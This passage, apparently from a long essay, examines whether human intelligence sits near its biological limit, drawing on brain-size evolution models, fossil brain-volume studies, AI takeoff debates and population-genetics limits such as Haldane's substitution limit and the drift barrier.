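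González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to avoid this problem by modelling how a brain helps supply the energy it uses. In their model, a female divides her energy as she grows between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain lets her acquire skills, which she uses to get more energy. She faces four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. They took the energy needs of each tissue from published measurements, varied the mixture of challenges, and looked for the mixture that led to the evolution of a human-sized brain in a human-sized body.

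The best match had about 60 per cent ecological challenges, 30 per cent cooperative ones, 10 per cent competition between groups and almost none between individuals. In the reconstruction for *Homo*, ecological challenges made brains larger and social challenges made them smaller, so these percentages don't show how much each challenge contributed to the large human brain. Cooperation reduced brain size because an individual could rely on her partner's skills and save the energy needed for her own. Competition between individuals either produced large brains in bodies that were too small or made food so hard to get that growing a brain was no longer worthwhile.

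Human-sized brains also evolved in the model only when learning remained useful as skills accumulated. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have had this effect, because a young person surrounded by skilled adults does not quickly run out of things to learn. But the model does not represent culture itself, as McElreath points out, and some of its predictions are sensitive to details such as how skill affects reproduction. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) does include culture, as a cause of larger brains and an influence on social life. González-Forero and Gardner's model also leaves out mate choice, since its population contains only females. Its results are better evidence that foraging could have been enough to produce human-sized brains than that the other accounts are wrong.

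The value of intelligence also depended on how long people lived. According to Econlib, the economist Arthur Robson argues that if our ancestors had died as young as chimpanzees do, hunter-gatherer parents could never have recovered the resources they put into raising slow-growing, large-brained children. The same brain could therefore have been worth growing in a safer place but not in a dangerous one.

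### Were chimpanzees selected for technology?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used the difference between intelligence and fitness to explain why humans overtook chimpanzees so suddenly, as part of a discussion of whether AI would improve just as abruptly. According to Christiano, chimpanzee evolution hardly selected for the ability to make technology, do science or accumulate culture. These abilities overlap only partly with what a chimpanzee needs, so it would be no surprise if fairly simple changes made chimpanzees much better at them. Selection also doesn't favor traits for benefits that appear only many generations later, and knowledge benefits groups far more than the individual who passes it on.

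Someone who has studied physics for years will learn abstract algebra quickly, to use an example from a comment thread on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A graph of that person's ability in algebra would show a sudden jump, even though their progress in physics had been steady. In the same way, technology could have jumped suddenly even if whatever selection was favouring evolved slowly and steadily.

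In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo finds Christiano's argument plausible but far from convincing. Culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are close to ours. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill survives for about ten learners in a chain, and at 95 per cent it survives for about twenty. A small improvement in copying could therefore make culture suddenly worthwhile. Ngo also notes that other behaviours that help a group have evolved, often by starting among relatives, so the weak benefit to individuals may not have stopped culture from evolving. He gave a 45 per cent chance that the main explanation is a lack of selection, 40 per cent that culture was of little use to such animals, and 15 per cent that it was too complex for them to acquire.

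Christiano's argument is more convincing about chimpanzees than about us. Our ancestors made tools and learned from one another for at least 80,000 generations, so selection had a long time to improve these abilities. But his point about groups also applies to humans. If someone invents a better spear and the neighbours copy it, their children eat as well as the inventor's. The covariance between inventiveness and relative fitness could then be close to zero even if the invention saved the whole band. The 2018 model starts from a different place but gives a similar result, since cooperation there also lets people benefit from skills they did not develop themselves. Selection on individuals may therefore have left intelligence well below the level that would have been best for everyone.

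### The brain that tripled

The breeder's equation shows that even weak selection could have tripled the volume of the human brain. From *Homo habilis* to the Ice Age skulls of *Homo sapiens*, mean brain volume rose by 890 millilitres, or about seven of today's standard deviations. Spread over the 48,000 generations in Gingerich's two periods of growth, that is roughly 0.00014 standard deviations per generation. If brain volume had a heritability of 0.5 and relative fitness varied as in the earlier example, the correlation between brain volume and fitness had to average only about 0.0006. Selection may have been much stronger at times and then reversed, but the total growth shows only that it favoured larger brains on balance.

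Selection may not have acted directly on the brain. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) turned the 2018 model into a simulation of change over time. In the simulation, brain size evolves from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, although the only trait under direct selection is the number of mature egg follicles, which sets fertility. Brains become larger because alleles that enlarge them also tend to increase fertility later in life. When that genetic covariance is set to zero, brain size does not evolve. An earlier study by other researchers had concluded that direct selection on brain size must have driven the increase, but it assumed that selection on other traits did not matter.

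This weakens the objection less than it appears to. The model has no direct selection on the brain because González-Forero made fertility depend only on follicles and kept survival constant. The simulated brain still contributes to fertility, because it provides the skills that bring in energy for the follicles. Most people would call that being favoured. The simulation does show that a brain can double in size when intelligence has no benefit beyond the food it brings in.

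A stronger form of the objection is that large brains use a lot of energy and take years to grow, so they must have brought benefits that outweighed these disadvantages for much of the Pleistocene. General problem-solving is a good candidate, so selection probably did favour more intelligence for long periods. But the benefits of growing from 600 to 1,400 millilitres do not show whether another 100 would have been a net advantage.

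## Whether the first species to build a civilisation is likely to be near the limit

Another argument that intelligence could exceed the human level is based on when civilisation appeared, and doesn't depend on why brains grew. Humans were the first species on Earth to develop advanced technology. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), writes that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". On this view, we hold our position because we got there first, which is no sign that we are especially well suited to it.

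The argument has three premises. Intelligence rose slowly as our ancestors evolved. Once it was high enough for civilisation, civilisation followed quickly, before intelligence could rise much further. And the level that civilisation requires is unrelated to the highest level that a genome can produce. If all three are true, we should expect to be just above the level that civilisation requires, and it would be a coincidence if the highest possible level were close to that.

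Some people in online debates go further and conclude that human intelligence was still rising when civilisation began. They reason that if it had already settled at the ancestral optimum, that optimum would have had to be just high enough for civilisation, which would also be a coincidence.

### Why farming came so late

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years but has farmed for only about 10,000, and cities depended on farming. If the earliest members of our species were already intelligent enough for civilisation, it still took nearly 300,000 years to appear.

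The way farming began suggests that people were intelligent enough to farm long before they did. People in ten or more regions started farming independently, many within a few thousand years of one another. Wheat growers in the Middle East had no contact with squash and maize growers in Mexico, because rising seas had flooded the land bridge between Asia and America. If farming had required higher intelligence, each of these populations would have had to evolve it separately at about the same time. It is much more likely that they all inherited enough intelligence from their common ancestors. Those ancestors lived at least 50,000 years ago, since the independent farming regions include parts of Africa whose people descend largely from groups that never left the continent. People therefore went about 40,000 years, or 1,600 generations, without farming even though they were intelligent enough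 to do it.

The usual explanation for the delay is climate. The last ice age ran from about 115,000 to 12,000 years ago, and when it ended, warmer and steadier weather made harvests more reliable in many places at once. Defenders of the threshold argument reply that climate explains only part of the delay. An earlier warm period, from roughly 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, lasted longer than the present one has so far, and there is no sign that anyone farmed then. People may not yet have been intelligent enough. But there were probably also far fewer of them, and they had inherited fewer techniques for gathering, grinding and storing seeds, either of which could have kept them from farming even if they were intelligent enough.

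Selection could have changed intelligence a great deal during a delay of 1,600 generations, even though that is short compared with the time since our line split from the chimpanzees'. In the earlier breeder's equation example, a correlation of 0.05 between intelligence and fitness raised the average by about 0.19 IQ points per generation. A correlation a tenth as strong would have added about 30 points over 1,600 generations. If selection still favoured more intelligence, people could have been well above the minimum by the time they began to farm. If it did not, they may already have reached their ancestral optimum. In either case, we have no reason to think they were only just intelligent enough.

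Accumulated culture could also have determined when civilisation began, because knowledge can grow while brains stay the same. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper on whether machines could rapidly improve themselves, Yudkowsky (2013) considers a sceptic who might argue that humans achieve so much more than chimpanzees largely because there are many of us and we pass on what we learn. On this view, a further increase in intelligence might bring much less than the last one did, because a species can begin to accumulate knowledge only once.

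Yudkowsky replies that culture depends on individual intelligence, since chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. He adds that we may have only begun to share knowledge, and might be one per cent of the way past the threshold compared with minds that could copy complete skills to one another. He considers whether the first one per cent brings most of the benefit, but notes that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech had.

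If culture determined when civilisation began, we can't use that date to tell when people became intelligent enough for it. But culture also lowers the intelligence that civilisation requires, since nobody has to invent more than a tiny part of it. This makes it more plausible that the requirement is far below the limit, but less certain where human intelligence lies between the two.

### Had brains stopped growing?

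If brain volume is any guide, intelligence was not rising just before farming began. DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023), in *Human brains have shrunk*, found an average of 1,458 millilitres for 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls between 300,000 and 11,700 years old, with no trend over that time. Their main critics, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, also found stable volume.

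Two broader studies suggest the opposite. In Gingerich's study, the last period of growth continues until about 10,000 years ago, but he grouped the fossils into steps of 100,000 years, so the whole history of our species spans only about three steps. Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew relative to bodies within *Homo sapiens* as well as within earlier species. Most of their skulls had no matching body mass, so they drew plausible values at random and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. That method is reasonable for studying the whole human line, but the studies of our species alone give a more direct answer.

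We would expect a long plateau if brain volume had reached its ancestral optimum. In the model that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared with the fossils, brain size peaks about 180,000 years ago and then falls by about 20 grams. Wiring could have kept improving while volume stayed the same, but fossils would not show it.

Researchers disagree about whether brains later became smaller. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) fitted connected straight lines to 981 skull volumes from the last 10 million years to estimate when the trend changed. Growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago and slowed about 1.5 million years ago. Then, about 3,000 years ago, volume began to fall roughly 50 times as fast as it had once risen. They suggested that people needed less brain once societies stored knowledge and made decisions collectively, and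 compared this with the evolution of ants that live in complex colonies.

Villmoare and Grabowski objected to the sample. More than half of the skulls came from two sources and had an assigned age of 100 years. Only 23 came from the period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, when the decline supposedly began. When they replaced the individual skulls with an average for each century, the decline disappeared.

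In their 2023 reply, DeSilva and colleagues pointed out that averaging by century can give a single skull as much weight as hundreds. They removed a disputed collection, added other skulls, and compared Ice Age brains with modern ones. The modern brains were 100 to 150 millilitres smaller, or about one standard deviation. They also listed 19 studies that reported a decline, with an average of 8.5 per cent. This is good evidence that brains shrank but much weaker evidence of when, because skulls from before and after 3,000 years ago would differ on average even if the decline had begun 10,000 years ago.

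Researchers still disagree about whether human brains have shrunk. Villmoare told Live Science, for *If humans are getting smarter, why are our brains shrinking?*, that there was still no evidence of a meaningful change. The anthropologist John Hawks told the same publication that brains had shrunk in some populations over the last 15,000 years, but that a worldwide trend was unclear because collections contain too many men of European ancestry. Brains in industrialising countries have grown again over the last 150 years, which Hawks attributes mostly to nutrition. Smaller bodies explain little of the earlier decline, as the 2021 study by DeSilva and colleagues cites an estimate that the fall in body mass would account for only 22 millilitres.

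Even if brains did shrink, people did not necessarily become much less intelligent. At today's correlation between brain volume and test scores, a fall of one standard deviation in volume predicts a loss of only 3.6 IQ points, which better wiring could have outweighed. More important for the threshold argument, none of these studies shows brains growing during the first several thousand years of farming, so larger brains were not what made civilisation possible at that time.

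### Do large brains level off at a common limit?

The remaining premise is that the level of intelligence civilisation requires is unrelated to the limit. This could be false if most lineages have low limits. Suppose that the highest intelligence each lineage could evolve follows a normal distribution, and that civilisation requires a level three standard deviations above the mean. Only about one lineage in 740 could ever reach that level, and the limits of those lineages would be on average only 0.28 standard deviations above it. The first species to build a civilisation might then be close to its own limit without any coincidence.

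Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues that lineages do run into such a limit. Whales and elephants have plenty of room for large brains, but their numbers of nerve cells and connections levelled off within about a factor of ten of ours. Cannell thinks human intelligence is also approaching a plateau, which depends on the brain's basic design. A longer childhood also has drawbacks, because people who have children sooner often leave more descendants.

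However, a limit known only to within a factor of ten could leave room for another step as large as the one from chimpanzees to us, since a chimpanzee's brain has about 30 per cent of the volume of a human's. Whales and elephants may also have stopped evolving greater intelligence for reasons specific to them. A whale has no hands with which to make tools, so extra intelligence might bring it few benefits even if its genome could produce it.

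Neanderthals offer better evidence of a common limit. Their line had separated from ours by 550,000 years ago, so much of the later brain growth in the two lines was probably independent. Yet DeSilva and colleagues found an average of 1,459 millilitres for Neanderthals from the last 115,000 years, one millilitre more than for *Homo sapiens* of the Ice Age. Such a close match is partly luck, since the Neanderthal average rests on 14 skulls, and Tattersall gives 1,567 millilitres for a group of ten. But the averages for the two species are close enough to suggest that similar drawbacks stopped the growth of both brains.

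Those drawbacks could have involved food or childbirth, in which case this would be a limit on brain volume in ancestral conditions and would not show how intelligent a brain of that volume could be. Other relatives had much smaller brains. *Homo naledi*, a South African species that lived at the same time as the Neanderthals, had a brain of 465 to 610 millilitres, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

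Cannell's other evidence comes from AI. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between making a language model larger and training it on more text. Cannell argues that by this standard, known as Chinchilla scaling, the human brain is already too large for the amount of information a person receives in a lifetime.

Critics doubt that a rule for language models applies to brains, and nobody knows how to convert a human life into units of training data. A person receives a few units per second if only words count, but millions if every signal in the optic nerves counts, since each nerve has about a million fibres. Even if the conversion were clear, the DeepMind result would not show that extra nerve cells are useless. A larger model can still do better with the same data, although using the extra computing to train on more data might have helped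 more.

Even if human intelligence has levelled off, that would put the average at its ancestral optimum, not at the biological ceiling.

### What growing brains imply about their benefits

Yudkowsky draws a different conclusion from the fossils, about how useful larger brains were while they were still growing. He thinks that most of the difference between *Australopithecus* and us must be in the wiring. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain of the old kind had been enough, it would probably have evolved much sooner. On this view, brains grew even though their wiring improved, which is evidence of how useful the extra size was, because a more efficient brain could have done the same work at a smaller size.

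Suppose that a brain of size *n* does *en* units of thinking, where *e* is the efficiency of its wiring, and that each unit of size lowers fitness by one unit because of the food it needs. The best size depends on how much the thinking adds to fitness. In one case, *q* units of thinking add 20√*q*, so more thinking always helps. In the other, each of the first 100 units adds 2, and further thinking adds nothing because 100 units are enough to outwit any deer. The table shows the best brain size before and after the wiring becomes twice as efficient.

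| Benefit of thinking | Best size when *e* = 1 | Best size when *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always increases (20√*q*) | 100 | 200 |
| Stops increasing at 100 units | 100 | 50 |

If more thinking always helps, better wiring favours a larger brain. Before the wiring improves, the last unit of a brain of size 100 adds 1 to fitness, which just offsets the fitness lost by maintaining it. Better wiring raises that gain to 1.41, so growing the brain increases fitness until the gain from the last unit falls back to 1, at size 200. If the benefit of thinking stops at 100 units, better wiring lets a brain of half the size do all the useful thinking.

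Yudkowsky infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains that better wiring raised the *marginal fitness return* on brain size, meaning the extra fitness from one more unit of brain. He compares this with the Jevons paradox in economics. For example, more efficient bulbs can lead people to spend more on lighting, unless their rooms are already as bright as they want.

The inference doesn't establish how intelligence increases with brain size. A larger brain may do more thinking, and more thinking may increase fitness, but the fossils show only the combined effect. High intelligence doesn't guarantee many children. Yudkowsky notes that the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many considered the cleverest person of his time, had only one. Brains can also grow without increasing returns from thinking. In the example where the brain doubles in size, four times as much thinking brings only twice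 the benefit.

Brains can also grow without any change in wiring. If food becomes twice as easy to get, the burden of each unit of brain falls to 0.5, and the best size in the first case rises from 100 to 400. Meat and cooking may have had this effect on early *Homo*. The brain's share of the body's energy could have grown to about 20 per cent in this way even if its returns were not unusually good, just as richer households often spend a larger share of their income on holidays even if holidays have not improved. Yudkowsky could reply that the returns must have been unusually good, because the body can use extra energy in any organ, but the safer conclusion is that the benefits of a larger brain did not level off sharply while brains were growing.

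Evidence that brains grew without bringing any benefit would refute even that. UA.News reported in *Study of 87 skulls questioned the role of selection in brain evolution* that Mark Hubbe and Katerina Harvati compared 87 fossil skulls of *Homo* with six models of evolution. They concluded that random change and long periods of stability explain the differences better than constant selection in one direction. This is a good reason to doubt that selection for larger brains was steady, but it is weaker evidence that larger brains brought no benefit. Selection that often changes direction can also produce a random-looking pattern, and an organ that uses as much energy as the brain could hardly have more than doubled in size by chance.

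Yudkowsky also says that if it had become much harder for selection to raise intelligence, each advance would have taken far longer than the one before. The fossils show no slowdown that large. At the rates DeSilva and colleagues estimated in 2021, brain volume was growing by a factor of 2.2 per million years until 1.5 million years ago, and by a factor of 1.5 per million years after that. Püschel and colleagues found that growth relative to body size sped up in later species.

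He would also expect other species to be close behind us, because the leader would have slowed down and given them time to catch up. Our lack of close rivals today is weak evidence against diminishing returns, because we may have replaced them. Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours, lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago and disappeared after *Homo sapiens* arrived.

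We cannot apply the inference from growth to the last 300,000 years if brain volume was flat for most of that time. Yudkowsky accepts that the benefits may have levelled off recently, so that improvements in wiring now lead to smaller brains. If brains have shrunk since the Ice Age, one explanation, given in the second row of the table, is that a smaller brain does just as much thinking on less food.

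## How slowly a useful mutation spreads

A mutation that improves the brain's wiring starts in one person and makes little difference to a population until most people carry it. An evolved level of intelligence is therefore evidence of a ceiling only if selection had enough time to reach it. Each useful mutation has to arise, survive while it is still rare, and then spread.

### Arising and surviving

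In mammals, copying errors change about one DNA letter in 100 million each generation, according to *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), a blog post by Yudkowsky. Suppose an improvement requires one particular letter to change into another particular letter. The original letter could change into any of three others, so the chance is about one in 300 million for each copy of the DNA. A population of 10,000 people has 20,000 copies, so the right mutation arises about once every 15,000 generations.

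Even a useful mutation usually disappears soon after it arises. A copy of an allele with selection coefficient *s* leaves an average of 1 + *s* copies in the next generation, but the actual number depends on luck. The chance that it leaves none is e^(−(1 + *s*)). This is 36 per cent for an allele with a one per cent advantage, barely below the 37 per cent for an allele with no effect. Michael Lynch's textbook chapter *The Population-Genetic Environment* (2021) points out that even a ten per cent advantage, far larger than biologists typically observe in nature, only reduces the chance to 33 per cent.

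The allele faces the same risk in each generation until it is common. Let *P* be the chance that it never dies out. It dies out only if every copy it leaves eventually does, which gives the equation 1 − *P* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*P*). For small *s* the solution is about 2*s*, a result that the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. So a mutation with a one per cent advantage has about a 2 per cent chance of lasting. Nearly all the risk of loss comes early, while copies are few. Once there are 200 copies, the chance that all of them die out is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent.

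If the right mutation arises every 15,000 generations and one in fifty lasts, a population waits an average of 750,000 generations for one that will spread. That is more than twice the time since our line split from the chimpanzees', so our ancestors could easily have missed an improvement that depended on one particular DNA letter. But if any of 1,000 different changes would work as well, the wait falls to 750 generations. The second case is probably closer to the truth for intelligence in general, because it depends on an extremely large number of sites.

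Haldane's formula assumes that everyone has the same chance of leaving children. Lynch explains that in real populations, a useful mutation's chance of lasting is about 2*s* × *N*ₑ/*N*, where *N* is the number of people and *N*ₑ is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. *N*ₑ is usually much smaller than *N*, partly because some people have far more children than others and partly because populations sometimes crash. A population that numbers 100,000 in nine generations out of ten but 1,000 in the tenth drifts like a steady population of about 9,200. More people produce more mutations, but if *N*ₑ stays the same, a smaller share of those mutations lasts, and the two effects cancel out. A common estimate of *N*ₑ for our ancestors is 10,000.

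### Spreading

Once an allele is safe from early loss, its progress is fairly predictable. The ratio of new copies to old ones grows by a factor of about 1 + *s* in each generation. It starts at roughly 1 to 2*N*, and when only one old copy is left it is roughly 2*N* to 1, so it has to grow by a factor of (2*N*)². This takes about

(2/*s*) × ln(2*N*) generations.

For *s* = 0.01 and *N* = 10,000, a useful mutation takes nearly 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years, to spread through the population. For more than half of that time, the new allele makes up less than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of the gene's copies.

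The formula slightly overestimates the time, because the alleles that survive the early generations are mostly ones that happened to multiply quickly. Correcting for chance at both the start and the end of the spread lowers the estimate to about 1,300 generations. Population size makes little difference, because the time depends only on its logarithm. For a population of eight billion, the uncorrected formula gives about 4,700 generations.

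Bostrom and Sandberg use similar figures to show how far evolution can lag behind. They say that a mutation with a 0.1 per cent advantage takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to go from 0.01 per cent of the population to 50 per cent, while one with a 10 per cent advantage takes only 92 generations. They call the mutation recessive, meaning that it affects only people with two copies, but their figures fit a mutation that works in a single copy. The ratio of new copies to old ones must then rise from 1:9,999 to 1:1, which takes ln(9,999)/*s* generations, where *s* is the advantage. As ln(9,999) is about 9.21, this gives 9,210 generations when *s* = 0.001 and 92 when *s* = 0.1.

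A fully recessive mutation would take far longer. If it makes up a proportion *p* of the copies, only *p*² of people have two of them, so *p* rises by about *sp*²(1 − *p*) per generation instead of *sp*(1 − *p*). To get the total time, one integrates 1/(*sp*²(1 − *p*)) from *p* = 0.0001 to *p* = 0.5:

(1/*s*) × (10,000 − 2 + 9.21) ≈ 10,007/*s* generations.

That is about ten million generations when *s* = 0.001, and 100,000 even when *s* = 0.1. The allele spends almost all of this time so rare that hardly anyone benefits from it. At the start, only one person in 100 million would have two copies. In a population of 10,000, chance would either remove such an allele or make it common long before selection could spread it, so our ancestors probably lost many useful recessive mutations.

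Selection had a reasonable amount of time to spread mutations that work in a single copy. The 80,000 generations since early *Homo* are enough for forty spreads of 2,000 generations one after another, and many more if they overlapped. The 400 generations since farming began allow far less. To go from 0.01 to 50 per cent in that time, an allele needs an *s* of 9.21/400, or about 0.023. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a review of published studies which found that selection on most traits in most species is fairly weak, so few alleles are likely to have had such a large advantage. New mutations have therefore had little chance to improve any ability that became useful only with farming or cities.

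### Advantages too small for selection

More time would not have helped with the smallest improvements, because drift outweighs selection on them. An allele with no effect on fitness has a 1 in 2*N* chance of reaching fixation. For an allele with selection coefficient *s*, that chance is multiplied by *x*/(1 − e^(−*x*)), where *x* = 4*N*ₑ*s*. The table gives this multiplier for an effective population size (*N*ₑ) of 10,000.

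| Size of effect on fitness | Helpful allele | Harmful allele |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.00005 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.0005 | 20 | almost 0 |

Selection and drift are about equally strong when *s* = 1/(2*N*ₑ), which here is 0.00005. If people leave two surviving children on average, this advantage amounts to one extra surviving child for every 10,000 carriers. Well below this level, called the *drift barrier*, a helpful allele does hardly better than a harmful one. Lynch reports effective population sizes from about 10,000 in some vertebrates to more than 100 million in many bacteria, so selection in bacteria can act on advantages thousands of times too small to matter in humans.

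In the earlier example, where intelligence correlates at 0.05 with relative fitness, each IQ point raises fitness by about 0.0017, so an allele that adds 0.03 points and has no other effect is right at the barrier. If the correlation were a tenth as strong, an allele would have to add 0.3 points to reach the barrier. Selection can still move the average by acting on many such alleles together, but it has little control over whether the population ends up with any particular one.

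Suppose a site has a better and a worse version that differ in fitness by 0.00005 and mutate into each other equally often. In the very long run, the population will have the worse version at 1/(1 + e²) of such sites, or about 12 per cent. If the difference is 0.00001, the figure is 40 per cent. Even an old population in a stable environment would therefore have many small flaws, and a genome without them would be better than any that selection had produced. Some of those flaws probably affect the brain, which is a good reason to expect the biological ceiling to be above the present level. How far above depends on how many such sites there are and whether their effects add up, and nobody knows either.

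### Haldane's limit on the number of substitutions

In 1957 Haldane argued that only a limited number of mutations can spread at once, because each one requires deaths. Such a limit would make slow spreading matter more. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) traces his reasoning and the long dispute over it.

His calculation is simplest for a species with one copy of each gene. When a proportion *p* of the population has the new allele, about *s*(1 − *p*)*N* individuals die each generation who would have lived if they had carried it. (Having fewer offspring counts in the same way.) Each generation, *p* rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*). Dividing the deaths by this rise and adding up over the whole spread gives a total of *N* × ln(1/*p*₀) deaths, where *p*₀ is the starting proportion. The total does not depend on the selection coefficient *s*, because weaker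 selection causes fewer deaths per generation but takes more generations.

If the allele starts at 1 in 10,000, the total number of deaths due to selection is 9.2 times the population, or 18.4 times in a species like ours with two copies of each gene. Haldane used 30 times to be cautious. He also assumed that selection could account for about 10 per cent of deaths, which allows a new allele to completely replace an old one, called a *substitution*, every 30/0.1 = 300 generations.

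At that rate, there has been time for about 270 substitutions across the whole body, not just the brain, since early *Homo*. This would be a strong reason to think that selection ran out of time. But the rate also seemed too slow to explain the large number of genetic differences between species, a puzzle known as Haldane's dilemma. The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most of these differences have no effect on fitness and spread by drift, which requires no extra deaths. Matheson and colleagues note that this solution looks less secure now, because several recent studies attribute a large share of protein changes to selection.

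Haldane's limit has two weak points. One is that he compared the average individual with an ideal one who had every useful allele then spreading. Warren Ewens pointed out that this ideal individual almost certainly does not exist. If 100 alleles are each halfway to fixation, the chance of having all of them is one in 2¹⁰⁰. Ewens instead used the fittest individual likely to exist in a population of a million, who would be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. If substitutions occur every *n* generations, the variance of fitness is about *s*/*n*. Setting 4.9 × √(*s*/*n*) equal to Haldane's 0.1 gives an *n* of just over 20 when *s* = 0.01.

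Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein found a version of the limit that does not depend on the ideal individual. A population can sustain only as many deaths as it has surplus offspring. If each adult leaves *k* offspring before selection acts, the shortest possible interval between substitutions is ln(1/*p*₀)/ln(*k*). That is 97 generations with *k* = 1.1, which matches Haldane's 10 per cent, and 13 with *k* = 2. John Maynard Smith had suggested that evolution could also avoid the limit if the individuals who die are those with the fewest useful alleles, because each death then helps several substitutions at once. But his model also assumed that the survivors could always restore the population, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that assumption.

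The other weak point is the 10 per cent figure, which later writers mostly copied from Haldane. Matheson and colleagues checked it against an experiment in which researchers grew 517 genetic types of thale cress, a small weed, in eight conditions. The share of deaths due to selection ranged from 8.5 to 95 per cent. People have far fewer offspring than cress, and the plants grew in pots, so we cannot apply these figures to our ancestors. They do show that 10 per cent is not a general maximum.

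If one substitution occurred every 20 to 97 generations, there was time for roughly 800 to 4,000 since early *Homo*. Haldane was right that selection uses up surplus offspring, but the resulting limit on substitutions is too uncertain to show that our ancestors had too little time.

Variation in fitness also limits how fast the average of any trait can change, and this limit requires no assumptions about individual genes. *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes* (Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues, 2023) describes the limit before deriving a tighter version. In each generation, the average can change by at most the trait's standard deviation multiplied by the standard deviation of relative fitness. If the latter is 0.5, as in the earlier examples, the limit is equivalent to 7.5 IQ points per generation, so it can hardly have held intelligence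 back.

### How much information selection can add

Some writers measure selection in information instead of deaths. One bit halves the number of possibilities, so specifying one of the four DNA letters takes two bits. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined the information in a genome by how unlikely it would be to arise by chance. He calculated that selection adds about 0.29 bits per generation, or about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

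Kimura's limit is essentially Haldane's in different units. An allele that starts at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching fixation by drift alone, so selection that makes fixation certain adds log₂(10,000), or 13.3, bits of information. In a species with one copy of each gene, the deaths Haldane calculated for the same allele total 9.2 times the population. Selection therefore adds 1.44 bits for each population's worth of deaths, whatever the starting frequency.

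In 1995 Robert Worden proposed a similar limit on information that shows up in an animal's body or behaviour. For example, if half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection leaves only blue eyes, the species has gained one bit. If each couple has *n* offspring, the limit is log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation, or one bit if each couple has four.

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to his original paper, Worden (2022) applied this to the brain. He estimated that animals have had brains for about 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain, its design contains at most 10 million bits. The human brain has been growing rapidly for only the last 2 million years, so Worden concluded that its design differs from that of other primate brains by at most a few per cent. At his illustrative rate, the 80,000 generations in that time would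 have added only 8,000 bits, which is what a computer uses to store 1,000 characters of plain text.

The physicist David MacKay had reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, each site in the genome is either good or bad, fitness is the number of good sites, and the less fit half of each generation dies. The population gains about one bit per generation through mutation alone, but can gain on the order of √*G* bits with sexual reproduction, where *G* is the number of sites. Worden says this could mean up to 10,000 bits per generation for humans.

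If a genome has 10,000 sites and each is good in half of the population, individuals have an average of 5,000 good sites, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the half with fewer good sites raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 sites. Sex provides the extra speed by mixing the survivors' genomes, so that some of their offspring have more good sites than any parent and selection can raise the average again.

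Worden objects that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting. He has a point, because by the standard measure 40 more good sites amount to only about half a bit. They raise the chance that any one of the 10,000 sites is good from 50 to 50.4 per cent. But the information grows with the square of that shift. After ten generations the average number of good sites has risen by about 320, which amounts to about 30 bits, even though only half of the individuals died in each generation. With a proper definition, MacKay's gains are much smaller than he said, but they still average more than one bit per generation.

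Worden's more important objection is that the effects of genes on fitness do not simply add up. Many enzymes work in chains, and if one of them fails, the whole chain fails. In his example, an innovation requires 40 bits and evolves in ten stages of four bits, each with a 2 per cent advantage. Each stage takes about 130 generations to become common, so the whole innovation takes 1,300, at a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. He sees no way for sex to speed this up.

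That calculation assumes the stages happen one after another. If each change is useful without the others, all ten can spread at the same time in different families and sex will combine them, so the innovation takes 130 generations instead of 1,300. With 1,000 such changes, the rate would be about 30 bits per generation. If each change is useful only once the previous one is common, Worden is right. He therefore disagrees with MacKay about whether many small changes each help by themselves. His point about enzymes matters less than it seems, because multiplying small effects is almost the same as adding them. Two changes that each raise fitness by 1 per cent together raise it by 2.01 per cent if their effects multiply and 2 per cent if they add.

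Yudkowsky ran into the same problem. In his 2007 post, he combined the limit of one bit per generation with the rate of copying errors and calculated that the human genome could contain at most 25 megabytes of meaningful information. He withdrew the figure when his own simulation failed to reproduce it. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, a later summary of the debate, concludes that Worden's result was either wrong or needed extra assumptions.

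Hledík, Barton and Tkačik proved a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022). They measured information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes from what they would be under mutation and drift alone. The most information a population can gain per generation is proportional to its size multiplied by the variation in fitness. This limit is higher than the older ones by a factor of the population size, but a population can approach it only if selection on each site is weak.

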